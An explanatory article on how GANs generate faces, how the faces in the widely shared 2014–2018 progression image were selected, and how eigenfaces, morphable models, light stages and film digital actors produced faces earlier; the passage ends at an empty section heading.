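# Progress in GAN face synthesis from 2014 to StyleGAN

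## How a generative adversarial network makes a face

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine learning method that trains two neural networks against each other, one making images and the other classifying images as real or generated. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training changes those weights in small steps until the outputs meet some goal. A GAN trained successfully on a large collection of face photographs can produce faces of people who do not exist. GANs produced the best-known computer-generated faces between 2014 and 2018, but other methods have since overtaken them, as GAN inventor Ian Goodfellow acknowledged in an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*.

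*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), from the Université de Montréal, introduced GANs in June 2014 and included small grey faces among its samples. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) proposed a more stable network design, DCGAN, which produced colour images of 64×64 pixels. *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu and Tuzel, 2016) linked two GANs, together called CoGAN, to make matching 128×128 faces with and without an attribute such as blond hair. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017), from the chip company Nvidia, reached 1024×1024 by starting training at 4×4 pixels and adding layers step by step. StyleGAN, also from Nvidia, followed in December 2018 with faces of the same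 size. The face progression image, which was widely shared to show how fast AI improves, is a row of sample faces from these five papers.

### From random numbers to an image

Face photographs of a given size follow a probability distribution in which pixel arrangements that look like a face are common and those that look like television static almost never occur. Nobody can write this distribution down, so a GAN instead uses a network called the generator, which computes an image from a short list of random numbers called the latent code. With the right weights, the generator turns random codes into images that follow the same distribution as the photographs.

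In DCGAN the latent code is a list of 100 numbers. The generator's first layer turns them into a small grid with many values in each cell, and four more layers each double the grid's width and height, producing a 64×64 colour picture. This picture is made up of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel.

The same code always gives the same face, and nearby codes give similar ones. When Liu and Tuzel picked two random codes and rendered the faces along the line between them, one person changed gradually into another. Radford and colleagues did arithmetic on codes. They took the code for a man with glasses, subtracted the code for a man without glasses and added the code for a woman without glasses, and the generator turned the result into a woman with glasses. This worked reliably only when each term was the average of three codes rather than a single code.

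An untrained generator has random weights and makes noise. Improving it requires a measure of how far an image is from looking real, which is hard to write by hand. Goodfellow told Bauman that the idea for GANs came out of an argument about this problem. Fellow students wanted to compare generated and real images by their average brightness, then by the correlation between every pair of pixels, then by the product of every triplet. An image of only 1,000 pixels has about 166 million triplets. Goodfellow suggested letting another neural network learn perhaps a thousand features worth checking. The students replied that training one network was hard enough without training another in its inner loop.

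The other network, the discriminator, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the image came from the training set. Because the discriminator is a smooth function, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the image's score. This set of directions, the gradient, is used to train the generator.

### The training loop

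The students had a point. Training the discriminator to completion after every change to the generator would cost far too much, and on a limited set of photographs it would overfit, that is, fit the peculiarities of those particular pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternated between the networks. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of random latent codes and run the generator on them. Take an equally large batch of photographs. (Radford and colleagues used batches of 128.)
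2. Run the discriminator on both batches. Change its weights slightly, so that the scores of photographs move towards 1 and the scores of generated images towards 0.
3. Draw fresh codes, generate new images and score them.
4. Keep the discriminator's weights fixed. Work backwards from the scores to the pixels and from the pixels to the generator's weights, and change those weights slightly so that the scores rise.

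The round then repeats thousands of times; Liu and Tuzel ran 25,000 rounds for a model of handwritten digits. The published algorithm allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which takes the least computation. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), written for the machine learning conference NIPS, Goodfellow still preferred one update each, but with both networks updated at the same time, which in his opinion worked best.

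The generator never receives a photograph and learns about faces only through the discriminator's gradient. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) describes this as a possible advantage, because pieces of the training images cannot pass directly into the generator's weights. Karras and colleagues describe the discriminator as something one discards after training, when it has no further use. Making a new face then takes a single pass of a new code through the generator.

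### The formula

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the whole contest as one expression:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph drawn from the distribution of photographs $p_{\text{data}}$, and $z$ is a latent code drawn from the distribution $p_z$. $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from $z$, and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's score for $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many draws. The logarithm is 0 when its argument is 1 and falls without limit as the argument approaches 0, so a confident mistake by the discriminator lowers $V$ sharply. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to maximize $V$ ($\max_D$) and the generator's weights to minimize it ($\min_G$), hence the name minimax.

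If the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every generated image 0.1, then $V = \log 0.9 + \log 0.9$, about −0.21. If the generated images improve until the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every image, $V$ drops to $2 \log 0.5$, about −1.39.

What is the best score that a discriminator could give, if the generator stood still? Take one possible image $x$ and suppose that photographs have density 0.6 there and generated images 0.2, where density means how thickly a distribution lies around a point. The part of $V$ that depends on the score at $x$ is

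$$0.6 \log D + 0.2 \log(1 - D)$$

Its slope, $0.6/D - 0.2/(1-D)$, is zero at $D = 0.75$. Other scores do worse: 0.75 gives −0.450, against −0.555 for 0.5 and −0.524 for 0.9. In general, with $p_g$ for the distribution of generated images, the optimal discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

and here that is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In a pile of half photographs and half generated images, three out of four images near $x$ would be photographs. So a score above one half marks a kind of image that the generator makes too rarely, and a score below one half marks a kind that it makes too often. Raising the scores moves generated images towards the places where they are missing. If the two distributions match, the optimal score is one half everywhere, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only solution of the game for networks that can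 represent any function. Real networks cannot, and after one small update per round the discriminator is at best close to $D^*$.

The formula also trains a generator badly. Early on, generated images look nothing like faces, the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and in that region $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat. The discriminator computes a raw score of any size and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid. When the raw score changes, $\log(1-D)$ changes at the rate $-D$, while $\log D$ changes at the rate $1-D$. For a generated image with $D = 0.01$, the first rate has size 0.01 and the second 0.99. The 2014 paper therefore recommends training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$. Both versions push the scores of generated images upwards and the game has the same resting point, but the new version pushes about a hundred times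 harder early in training, when scores are this low.

With the replacement, the generator's goal is no longer the exact opposite of the discriminator's, so a single $V$ no longer describes the game. In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow presents the replacement as a heuristic not motivated by theory. He still prefers it to the other obvious remedy, deliberately weakening the discriminator, because only an accurate discriminator estimates the ratio of densities correctly. Later researchers tried different loss functions (formulas for what each network should minimise), and Progressive GAN mostly uses one of those.

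### Mode collapse

A mode is a peak of a distribution, a region where examples cluster. Mode collapse is a failure in which a generator turns many latent codes into the same image, or into a few kinds of image. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and advised against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

The generator's loss scores images one at a time, so it does not reward variety. Suppose the discriminator gives one face a score of 0.7 and each face in a varied batch of 128 a score of 0.6. Until the discriminator changes, 128 copies of the 0.7 face score better than the varied batch. When the discriminator updates, that face's score drops, and the generator may switch to another face. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reproduces a toy experiment by Luke Metz and colleagues in which this happened. The training data formed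 several separate clusters in a plane, and the generator covered only one at a time, moving to another as the discriminator learned to reject its output.

Accounts differ on how often mode collapse happens. Radford and colleagues describe collapse of all samples to a single point as a common failure, which they prevented in deep generators with batch normalization, a step that rescales the values inside the network. A year or so later, Goodfellow called complete collapse rare and partial collapse common. In partial collapse, a generator might produce many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of one dog. By then most GANs followed the DCGAN design at least loosely, which probably explains much of the difference.

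The practical loss may itself be part of the cause. The rates worked out above act as weights on the samples in a batch. Under the original formula, an image that scores 0.75 has weight 0.75 and one that scores 0.25 has weight 0.25; under $\log D$ the weights swap. But a high score marks a kind of image that the generator makes too rarely, so the new loss gives the least weight to the samples that the generator should produce more often. Eide, Solberg and Kåsen (2020) argue in *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* that this inverted weighting makes a GAN prone to dropping modes. Their alternative, which keeps the original weighting without the flat region, covered more modes and trained more stably on handwritten digits and on a standard set of small photographs. These were very simple networks, and digits are much simpler than 1024×1024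 portraits, so the result is little evidence of how much the effect mattered for the famous faces. Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial had instead blamed the training procedure, since GANs with several different cost functions all tended to settle on a few modes.

### Scoring a set of faces

A collapsed generator can still make one excellent portrait, so judging a GAN requires measuring variety as well as quality. The usual measure in this field is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017).

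To compute it, they run all the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a network already trained to classify photographs. They ignore its class labels and read off the values in a late layer, which gives each image a list of numbers describing its visual content. Each set of images is now a cloud of points. They summarise each cloud by its mean and its covariance (how widely the numbers spread and how they vary together), treat both clouds as bell-shaped, and calculate

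$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ those for the real ones, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single number per image, the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the generated images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the real ones mean 1 and standard deviation 2, then FID is $(0-1)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 2$. (Strictly this is a squared distance, but it is the figure that papers report.) Lower is better, and 0 means that the two summaries agree.

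Mode collapse raises FID because the generated images have less spread than the real ones. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a generator produces only the image at 0, the means match but the generated set has no spread, so FID is 1. FID measures a set of images, so a single portrait has no FID.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging celebrity photographs in graded steps with blur, noise, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in unrelated pictures. FID rose with the damage each time. They say it also matches human judgement, though graded damage is weaker evidence for that than people's ratings would be. FID compares only means and covariances, so two sets of image features that share both get a score of 0 however much they differ otherwise.

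A DCGAN trained on celebrity faces reached a best score of 21.4 when both networks used the same learning rate (the size of the weight changes), and 12.5 when each had its own (lower is better). That is a large difference, given that the network design stayed the same. The runs with a shared rate all diverged, and their best score came at 70,000 updates, compared with 225,000 for separate rates. The table lists the same two scores for a set of house-number photographs, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

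## The published pictures from 2014 to 2018 and how they were chosen

The face progression image shows one face from each paper, whereas FID compares thousands of generated images with thousands of photographs. The image's value as evidence therefore depends on where each face came from and who picked it.

### Two versions of the row

Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the version with four faces in February 2018 in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of security threats by 26 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. In the caption they credit the original GAN, DCGAN, CoGAN and Progressive GAN papers, in that order, but give no figure numbers or reason for choosing these faces. In the text they call the newest synthetic images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs". Karras and colleagues, who made the newest of the four faces, were more careful.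 They wrote in 2017 that there was "a long way to true photorealism", although they felt that convincing realism might now be within reach, especially for celebrity portraits.

Ian Goodfellow posted the version with five faces on Twitter on 15 January 2019, with the words "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" and links to five papers. Two articles that embed the tweet, Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks* and a history of GANs from FloydHub, give the same wording and date. Four of the links lead to the papers that Brundage and colleagues had credited, and the fifth leads to the StyleGAN paper by Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. The tweet probably extends the earlier figure, though Goodfellow gave no credit beyond the links and did not say which figure each face came from.

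The papers came out in June 2014, November 2015, June 2016, October 2017 and December 2018, a span of four and a half years. The gaps between them range from 7 months (DCGAN to CoGAN) to 17 months (the original GAN to DCGAN), so a row with one face per year makes the steps look more even than they were.

| Year | Paper | Training photographs | Size and colour | Numbers per image | How the authors chose the faces they printed |
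|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Toronto Face Database | 48×48, grey | 2,304 | Random draws |
| 2015 | Radford and colleagues | About 350,000 faces from web searches | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | Not stated |
| 2016 | Liu and Tuzel | CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs | 128×128, colour | 49,152 | Faces on lines between random codes; choice of lines not stated |
| 2017 | Karras and colleagues | CelebA-HQ, 30,000 images | 1024×1024, colour | 3,145,728 | "Selected" in the main face figure |
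| 2018 | Karras and colleagues | FFHQ, 70,000 images | 1024×1024, colour | 3,145,728 | "Uncurated" in the main face figure, but drawn with truncation |

### How the faces got into the papers

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described their samples as "fair random draws, not cherry-picked" and printed the nearest training photograph beside them so that readers could check for copying. They also printed the generator's actual output. They noted that most papers on other generative models showed the average image for a given setting of the model's hidden variables. Averaging tends to make a model's output look better because it removes noise.

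Radford and colleagues did not explain how they chose their faces. They printed some in the demonstration of arithmetic on codes, some in a series of turning heads and the rest on a page of further samples. The arithmetic needed hand-picked inputs, since someone had to find three generated men with glasses before averaging their codes. To build their own training set, they took the names of people born in the modern era from DBpedia, a public database, and collected 3 million web images of 10,000 of them. A face detector then found about 350,000 faces of sufficient resolution. The 64×64 in the table is the size they state for their bedroom generator, because they give none for the faces.

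Liu and Tuzel did not say whether the random pairs of codes used to generate their published faces were the first pairs they tried. In each CoGAN, one generator trained only on CelebA faces with a given attribute and the other only on faces without it. The group with the attribute was often several times smaller.

Progressive GAN is the only one of the five papers that explicitly says faces were picked. Karras and colleagues introduce their main figure of celebrity portraits as "selected" images. They call their sets of bedrooms, animals and other subjects "non-curated", along with their samples of small photographs, but they describe the larger set of faces in the appendix only as "additional". Six more faces, in the opening figure, came from a version trained with a different loss function.

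A year later, the main grid of StyleGAN faces was uncurated. Karras and colleagues generated it with truncation, which improves the average quality of the faces but reduces their variety, and they calculated FID without it. The scores and the sample faces therefore come from slightly different sets of images.

Whoever assembled the row of faces made a second selection, however the pictures in each paper had been chosen. Even a grid of random samples contains better and worse faces, and that person had to pick one.

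### The growth in size

A face of 48×48 grey pixels consists of 2,304 numbers. A 1024×1024 colour face consists of 3,145,728, about 1,365 times as many. Most of that growth came in one step:

- The original GAN to DCGAN: 5.3 times
- DCGAN to CoGAN: 4 times
- CoGAN to Progressive GAN: 64 times
- Progressive GAN to StyleGAN: no change

Part of the growth comes from the choice of photographs. The 2014 face is grey because the photographs in the Toronto Face Database are grey. In the same figure, Goodfellow and colleagues printed colour samples from GANs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs. Each of those images has 3,072 numbers, more than each face has, and a 1024×1024 image has 1,024 times as many pixels. The change from grey to colour is the most obvious difference between the 2014 and 2015 panels, but it does not show an advance in what GANs could do.

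Karras and colleagues had to make their own dataset of large images, because virtually all the public datasets in earlier GAN papers had images between 32×32 and 480×480 pixels. They built CelebA-HQ from the original files behind CelebA, which ranged from 43×55 to 6732×8984 pixels. They ran each file through a network that removes compression damage and another that enlarges images fourfold, so some of the fine detail in the training portraits came from the enlarging network and not from a camera. They then used the marked positions of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop each picture, and scaled it to 1024×1024. After processing all 202,599 images, they ranked the results with a measure that penalises blur and kept the best 30,000, about 15%.

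Printing the faces in a row at equal size hides most of this growth in resolution. In panels 256 pixels wide, the 2014 face is enlarged to more than five times its original width, which makes it look blurrier, and the 2017 face loses 15 of every 16 pixels. Many of the visible differences between the later panels must therefore be in face shape, lighting and hair, which can be seen with far fewer than a million pixels.

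### Whether each face was the best of its year

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they did not claim their samples were better than those of existing methods, but believed them to be at least competitive with the better generative models. Their panel therefore may not show the best face that AI could make at the time.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) reports one measurement on faces. A GAN gives no formula for the probability of a particular image, so the researchers estimated one from its samples. They placed a small bell-shaped bump on each generated sample, added up the bumps to get a smooth distribution, and calculated the probability density it gave to real faces that the generator had not seen in training. The score is the average logarithm of that density, and higher is better.

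| Model | Score on the Toronto Face Database | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked contractive autoencoder (networks that compress and rebuild images) | 2110 | 50 |
| GAN | 2057 | 26 |
| Deep belief network | 1909 | 66 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 1890 | 29 |

The autoencoder is 53 points ahead of the GAN. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that gap is about 56, so the gap is not statistically significant. On handwritten digits the GAN scored highest, with 225 against 214 for the runner-up. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the estimate has fairly high variance and works badly for high-dimensional data, but they knew of nothing better. In 2015, Radford and colleagues declined to use likelihood scores, calling them a poor metric. They also described the 2014 GAN's images as "noisy and incomprehensible". The 2014 panel is a fair sample from a new method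 that roughly matched its rivals on a measure few people would now trust.

CoGAN is a stranger choice because its purpose was not to make better faces. Liu and Tuzel wanted a system that could produce matching images in two styles, such as the same person with and without glasses, without training on matched pairs. Such pairs are hard to collect; for blond hair, they point out, the subjects would have to dye their hair. They gave two generators the same latent code and made them share weights in the early layers, which decide the broad content of the picture. Only the late layers, which add detail, could differ. Each generator had its own discriminator and its own set of photographs. The easiest way for the pair to produce two convincing images was then to generate the same person in both styles.

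Liu and Tuzel tested whether CoGAN's paired pictures matched, using handwritten digits. One generator drew a digit and the other drew its outline, which they checked against an outline computed from the digit. The pixels agreed 95.2% of the time, against 90.9% for a single GAN that received the style as an extra input. When the second picture was a negative of the digit, the figures were 96.7% and 77.8%. For faces, they published only pictures. They did not compare CoGAN with earlier work because they knew of no other method that could do the same task, and they credited better image quality to other papers, including DCGAN.

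Nothing in their paper suggests that this was the best generated face of 2016. It may have been included in the row because it was twice as wide as DCGAN's faces. Even so, its place in the row makes it look like that year's advance. The Decoder, a news site that went through the five linked papers year by year, wrote that the fake portraits had again become more credible in 2016 but were still easy to recognise as fakes.

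### Faces that the row leaves out

The largest jump in the row is between CoGAN in June 2016 and Progressive GAN in October 2017, but other work appeared between them. In March 2017 David Berthelot, Thomas Schumm and Luke Metz published BEGAN, a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder. It made colour faces of 128×128 pixels, the same size as CoGAN's. They look cleaner and more regular, though I am judging by eye because Liu and Tuzel gave no score for their faces. Marco Marchesi also showed GAN images of about a million pixels in 2017, before Progressive GAN. Karras and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that he used a different dataset and that their own results are far more varied and of higher quality.

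Adding BEGAN to the row makes the change in appearance look more gradual, though the 64-fold step in face size remains. Karras and colleagues also trained a version of Progressive GAN on ordinary CelebA at 128×128, a size that other GANs could already manage. They said only that they felt the quality was "at least comparable to the best published results so far". Much of the drama of the 2017 panel comes from producing such faces at 1024×1024.

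Glow, which Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal published in July 2018, is not a GAN. Every step of its network can run backwards, so it can calculate the exact probability of an image, and training raises the probability of real photographs directly, without a discriminator. Its faces were 256×256, or 196,608 numbers, one sixteenth of Progressive GAN's output nine months earlier. Adding Glow to the row would make progress look less smooth, because the image size would drop before StyleGAN, and would change the subject from GANs to image generation in general. Goodfellow's wording, "GAN progress", accurately excludes Glow, but people easily drop it when they share the picture as a measure of AI as a whole. A row built from the best face of any kind would probably still end with Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. Glow mainly shows that a strong group using another method could be well behind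 the leaders in 2018.

### What one face per paper can show

A single generated face proves that a system could make at least one image of that quality by a certain date. For example, if a GAN produced a 1024×1024 portrait of a nonexistent person in 2017, then GANs could make such portraits by that year, however many failed images were discarded.

A published face does not show how often the generator succeeds. If 1% of a generator's faces are convincing, someone who looks through 500 random draws has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one convincing face ($1 - 0.99^{500}$). That face can look exactly like one from a generator that succeeds every time. The picture also cannot rule out mode collapse.

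A picture alone can't show whether a face is new, because a copied training photograph would look convincing too. To check for copying, Goodfellow and colleagues and, in 2017, Karras and colleagues printed the training images nearest to their generated ones. Radford and colleagues chose not to run such a search, because a small shift or other change to a copied picture is enough to make the search miss it. They instead checked whether generated bedrooms, rather than faces, changed smoothly as they moved between input codes, since sudden jumps could be a sign of memorisation.

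Selection does not explain all the improvement across the row. The 2014 and 2018 papers at its ends both contain grids of faces that nobody hand-picked, so readers can compare them directly. The 2014 grid has small grey faces, while the 2018 grid, helped somewhat by truncation, has detailed colour portraits, including people in glasses and hats. This comparison is much more reliable than one for any single step in between, where the researchers either selected their faces or did not say whether they had.

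Every panel also comes from a system trained only on faces. Goodfellow posted a similar row, covering two years, for GANs that make many kinds of object with one network. The blog post *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis*, on a paper of the same name by Brock and colleagues, reproduces both rows. Its writer calls making many kinds of object much harder and expects less stunning pictures from it. Dogs, which were common in the training photographs, came out very well in the paper, but a piece of lettuce in one burger turned into melted cheese.

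## Computer-made faces before generative networks

The face progression image starts in 2014, but people had been making faces with computers since at least 1972. Film studios wanted a convincing copy of one actor and would spend years on it. Computer vision researchers wanted a compact mathematical description of faces in general, which could also produce new faces. By 2009 both groups had results that look more like photographs than the small grey faces of the first GAN.

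### A face as an average plus weights

In 1987 Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby showed that a small set of standard pictures can be used to approximate many face photographs. In *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (1991), Turk and Pentland used this idea to recognise people and called the standard pictures eigenfaces.

A greyscale photograph of 256×256 pixels is a list of 65,536 brightness values. Turk and Pentland averaged a set of such photographs pixel by pixel and subtracted the average from each one. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the pattern along which the faces vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each pattern has one value per pixel, so a computer can display it as a picture. It looks like a ghostly face, lighter or darker than plain grey wherever the training faces differ.

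If $\Gamma$ is a photograph, $\Psi$ the average face and $u_k$ the eigenface number $k$, then

$$w_k = u_k^{T}(\Gamma - \Psi), \qquad \Gamma \approx \Psi + \sum_k w_k u_k$$

The first formula computes a weight by multiplying the face's difference from the average by the eigenface, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. The second formula rebuilds the face from its weights. For example, a picture might have only two pixels, with an average of (100, 100) and a single eigenface (0.6, 0.8). A face with the values (130, 140) differs from the average by (30, 40), so its weight is 0.6 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. Adding 50 times the eigenface to the average gives (130, 140) again, so the single weight is enough to recover both pixel values.

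Sirovich and Kirby tried this on 115 photographs of white men, taken under controlled conditions. About 40 weights per face were enough to rebuild cropped versions with an error of about 2%.

Like the latent code of a GAN, the weights are a short list of numbers that a computer turns into a face. Choosing new weights gives a new face, but usually a blurry one. Suppose a pixel near the hairline has brightness 20 in one photograph, where it shows dark hair, and 200 in another, where it shows skin. An equal mixture gives 110, which matches neither hair nor skin. The blur didn't matter much to Turk and Pentland, because recognising a person does not require an accurate picture.

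### The morphable model

Mixing photographs of faces fails partly because the same pixel shows different parts of different faces. Blanz and Vetter (1999), in *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces*, avoided this by using 3D scans and matching the faces point by point before mixing them. They noted that designing a natural-looking face of a person who did not exist usually required an artist and a lot of manual work at the time.

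Four years later, Blanz and Vetter (2003) described the model more fully in *Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model*. They list scans of 100 men and 100 women aged 18 to 45, one of them Asian and the others white. A laser scanner measured the distance to the head and the head's colour at 512 heights and 512 angles. The subjects wore bathing caps, and the researchers trimmed the scans along the edge of the cap and cut off the back of the head, so the model has no hair.

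A program then matched each scan to a reference face with 75,972 points, so that, for example, the point on the tip of the nose was the same point in all 200 faces. Three coordinates per point give a list of 227,916 numbers for the shape. Red, green and blue values give a second list of the same length for the colour, which the researchers call texture. Principal component analysis on each set of lists produces

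$$S = \bar{s} + \sum_{i=1}^{199} \alpha_i s_i, \qquad T = \bar{t} + \sum_{i=1}^{199} \beta_i t_i$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{t}$ are the average shape and texture, $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the components, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the weights. (From 200 examples there are at most 199 components.) The analysis also gives the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each weight among the scanned people, and with it an estimate of how common a shape is:

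$$p(S) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

As an example with invented numbers, a point on the cheek of the average face might lie 60 mm from the middle of the head. Raising the first weight by one standard deviation, with all other weights at zero, might move that point outwards by 1.5 mm, to 61.5 mm.

| First weight, in standard deviations | Position of the cheek point | Density compared with the average face |
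|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 mm | 1 |
| 1 | 61.5 mm | 0.61 |
| 2 | 63.0 mm | 0.14 |
| 3 | 64.5 mm | 0.01 |

The other 75,971 points move at the same time, each by its own amount, so the whole head changes shape smoothly. The colours stay the same because they have separate weights. A program can use the last column to avoid faces that rarely occur. Users could also rate a set of faces for an attribute such as body weight or gender, and the system learned from the ratings how to change that attribute in any face.

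The model could also recover a 3D face from one photograph. In the 2003 version this works as follows:

1. A person clicks on about seven points in the photograph, such as the corners of the eyes, and on the matching points of the model.
2. The program starts from the average face, seen and lit from the front, and turns and slightly deforms it to fit those points.
3. It draws the face, compares the drawing with the photograph, and adjusts the weights, the pose, the camera's focal length and the lighting to make the two more alike. It repeats this many times.
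4. It refines the eyes, nose, mouth and surrounding area separately.

The user can then rotate the head, make it fatter or thinner, or have it frown or smile, and put it back into the photograph. Few GANs before 2018 offered such exact control.

Blanz and Vetter's model was better at controlling faces than at making them convincing. Each texture is a weighted sum of scanned textures, so fine detail such as eyebrows and beards averages out. Li, Bolkart and colleagues, who built a later face model called FLAME, say that simple general models of this kind "lack realism" and that the early ones came mostly from scans of young Europeans with neutral expressions. Blanz and Vetter thought their model seemed to work well beyond those groups when they used it for face recognition, but they expected more diverse scans to improve it.

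### Light stages and Digital Emily

A convincing face needs realistic skin, and the look of skin changes with the lighting. In 2000 the graphics researcher Paul Debevec and his colleagues presented the light stage, a device that records how a person's face responds to light from all directions. The first version moved a single spotlight in a spiral around the person while a video camera recorded, which took less than a minute, according to *The Light Stages and Their Applications to Photoreal Digital Actors*.

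Light adds up, so a weighted sum of these pictures shows the same face in the light of new surroundings. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 with the lamp on the left and 0.5 with the lamp on the right, then twice as much light from the left and half as much from the right gives 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. The sum reproduces highlights, shadows and the glow of light inside the skin correctly because each picture already contains them. It also stays sharp because every picture shows the same person sitting still, whereas eigenfaces blur because they mix different people.

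Debevec told Cartoon Brew that the second light stage, which used an arc of strobe lights, helped create digital actors for *Spider-Man 2* and *Superman Returns*. The digital actors looked real even in some close-ups, but only with mild facial movement.

*Creating a Photoreal Digital Actor* (Alexander, Rogers and colleagues, 2009) describes an attempt to make a face that could also talk. The facial animation company Image Metrics and the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies filmed the actress Emily O'Brien speaking, then replaced her face in the video with a computer-made copy called Digital Emily.

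On 24 March 2008 O'Brien spent about 90 minutes in a light stage with 156 LED lamps while the team scanned her face 37 times, covering 33 expressions. Each scan consisted of 15 photographs taken in under three seconds. Polarising filters on the lamps and the camera separated the shine on her skin from the light that had scattered inside it. The scattered light gives the skin its colour but blurs its surface detail. The shine shows pores and fine wrinkles, so the team used it to sharpen the 3D shape.

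The finished scans were accurate to 0.1 mm and had about three million polygons each, far too many to animate. The team reduced the neutral face to 4,000 polygons and stored the other expressions as blendshapes, which list how far each point moves from its position in the neutral face. An animator creates an expression by adding weighted blendshapes to the neutral face. The morphable model uses the same formula, but here the weights change one woman's expression and not her identity. Software extracted O'Brien's movements from the video, with an animator setting the pose in a few frames. Maps of the scanned wrinkles restored the fine detail.

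Alexander and colleagues list the work that went into it:

| Stage | Time | People |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 1.5 hours | 3 technicians |
| Processing 37 scans | 10 days | 1 artist |
| Building the controls for 75 blendshapes | 3 months | 1 artist |
| Animating 90 seconds of video | 2 weeks | 2 animators |
| Rendering and combining with the video | 3 months | 1 artist |

That is about seven and a half person-months for one face in one 90-second scene, not counting tool development. The team expected a second face to take much less work.

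Alexander and colleagues write that people generally accepted the result as a real face. They report no test on viewers, and they were not neutral judges because they had made the face themselves. The hair, ears, neck and body also came from the original video, which made the job easier. According to fxguide's *The art of digital faces at ICT* (2013), the resolution was never high enough for a tight close-up. By 2013, a year before the first GAN paper, the same institute and the games company Activision had made a face that a computer could draw in real time, as described in *Digital Ira* by Alexander, Fyffe and colleagues.

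### Digital people in films

Results in films varied a lot. In the *Matrix* sequels of 2003, digital copies of Keanu Reeves and Hugo Weaving fought each other, mostly in wide shots. Alexander and colleagues judged the still renderings notably realistic, but the moving faces had less convincing skin. In *Beowulf* (2007) every character was computer-made, and a *Variety* reviewer wrote that the figures "look eerily close to storefront mannequins".

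In *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008), Brad Pitt plays a man who is born old and grows younger. Smaller actors play his body at first, and the studio Digital Domain successfully replaced their heads with a digital head of Pitt as an old man. Make-up artists sculpted Pitt at ages 60, 70 and 80 as models for the digital heads, and Pitt performed the lines in front of four video cameras.

Computer Graphics World's *What's Old is New Again* (2009) reports that 155 artists worked on the film at the peak, most of them for a year and a half. Building the controls for the faces took nine months, one artist worked on the hair for a year, and some shots went through more than 100 versions. Software could turn Pitt's recorded performance into a first version of the movement. In shots where Pitt sat and thought, visual effects supervisor Eric Barba said the digital head at first "looks like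 a dead guy", and animators had to fix it by hand.

Alexander and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 200 person-years for the character, which fits these staff numbers. The digital head is in 325 shots of about 100 frames each, or about 23 minutes at 24 frames per second. The usual figure of 52 minutes, which Digital Domain's *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* repeats, is probably the length of the part of the film in which the head appears. Using the shorter figure, each minute of digital face took about nine person-years, compared with about five person-months for Digital Emily, who only had to sit and talk.

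The film won the Academy Award for visual effects. LAist's *Building the Curious Faces of Benjamin Button* reports rave reviews and 13 Oscar nominations for the film as a whole. Alexander and colleagues say the character was "universally lauded", but both of their institutions had worked on it. The award is better evidence that experts found the face convincing, although they knew it was an effect and were not trying to tell it from a real one.

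Later films did not always reach this level. Critics found the young Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator Salvation* (2009) unconvincing. The live-action film *Rogue One* (2016) recreated Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, as he looked in the first *Star Wars* film (1977), but the studio was still copying one particular person. The CoGAN faces of the same year were motionless and 128 pixels wide.

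### New people from statistics

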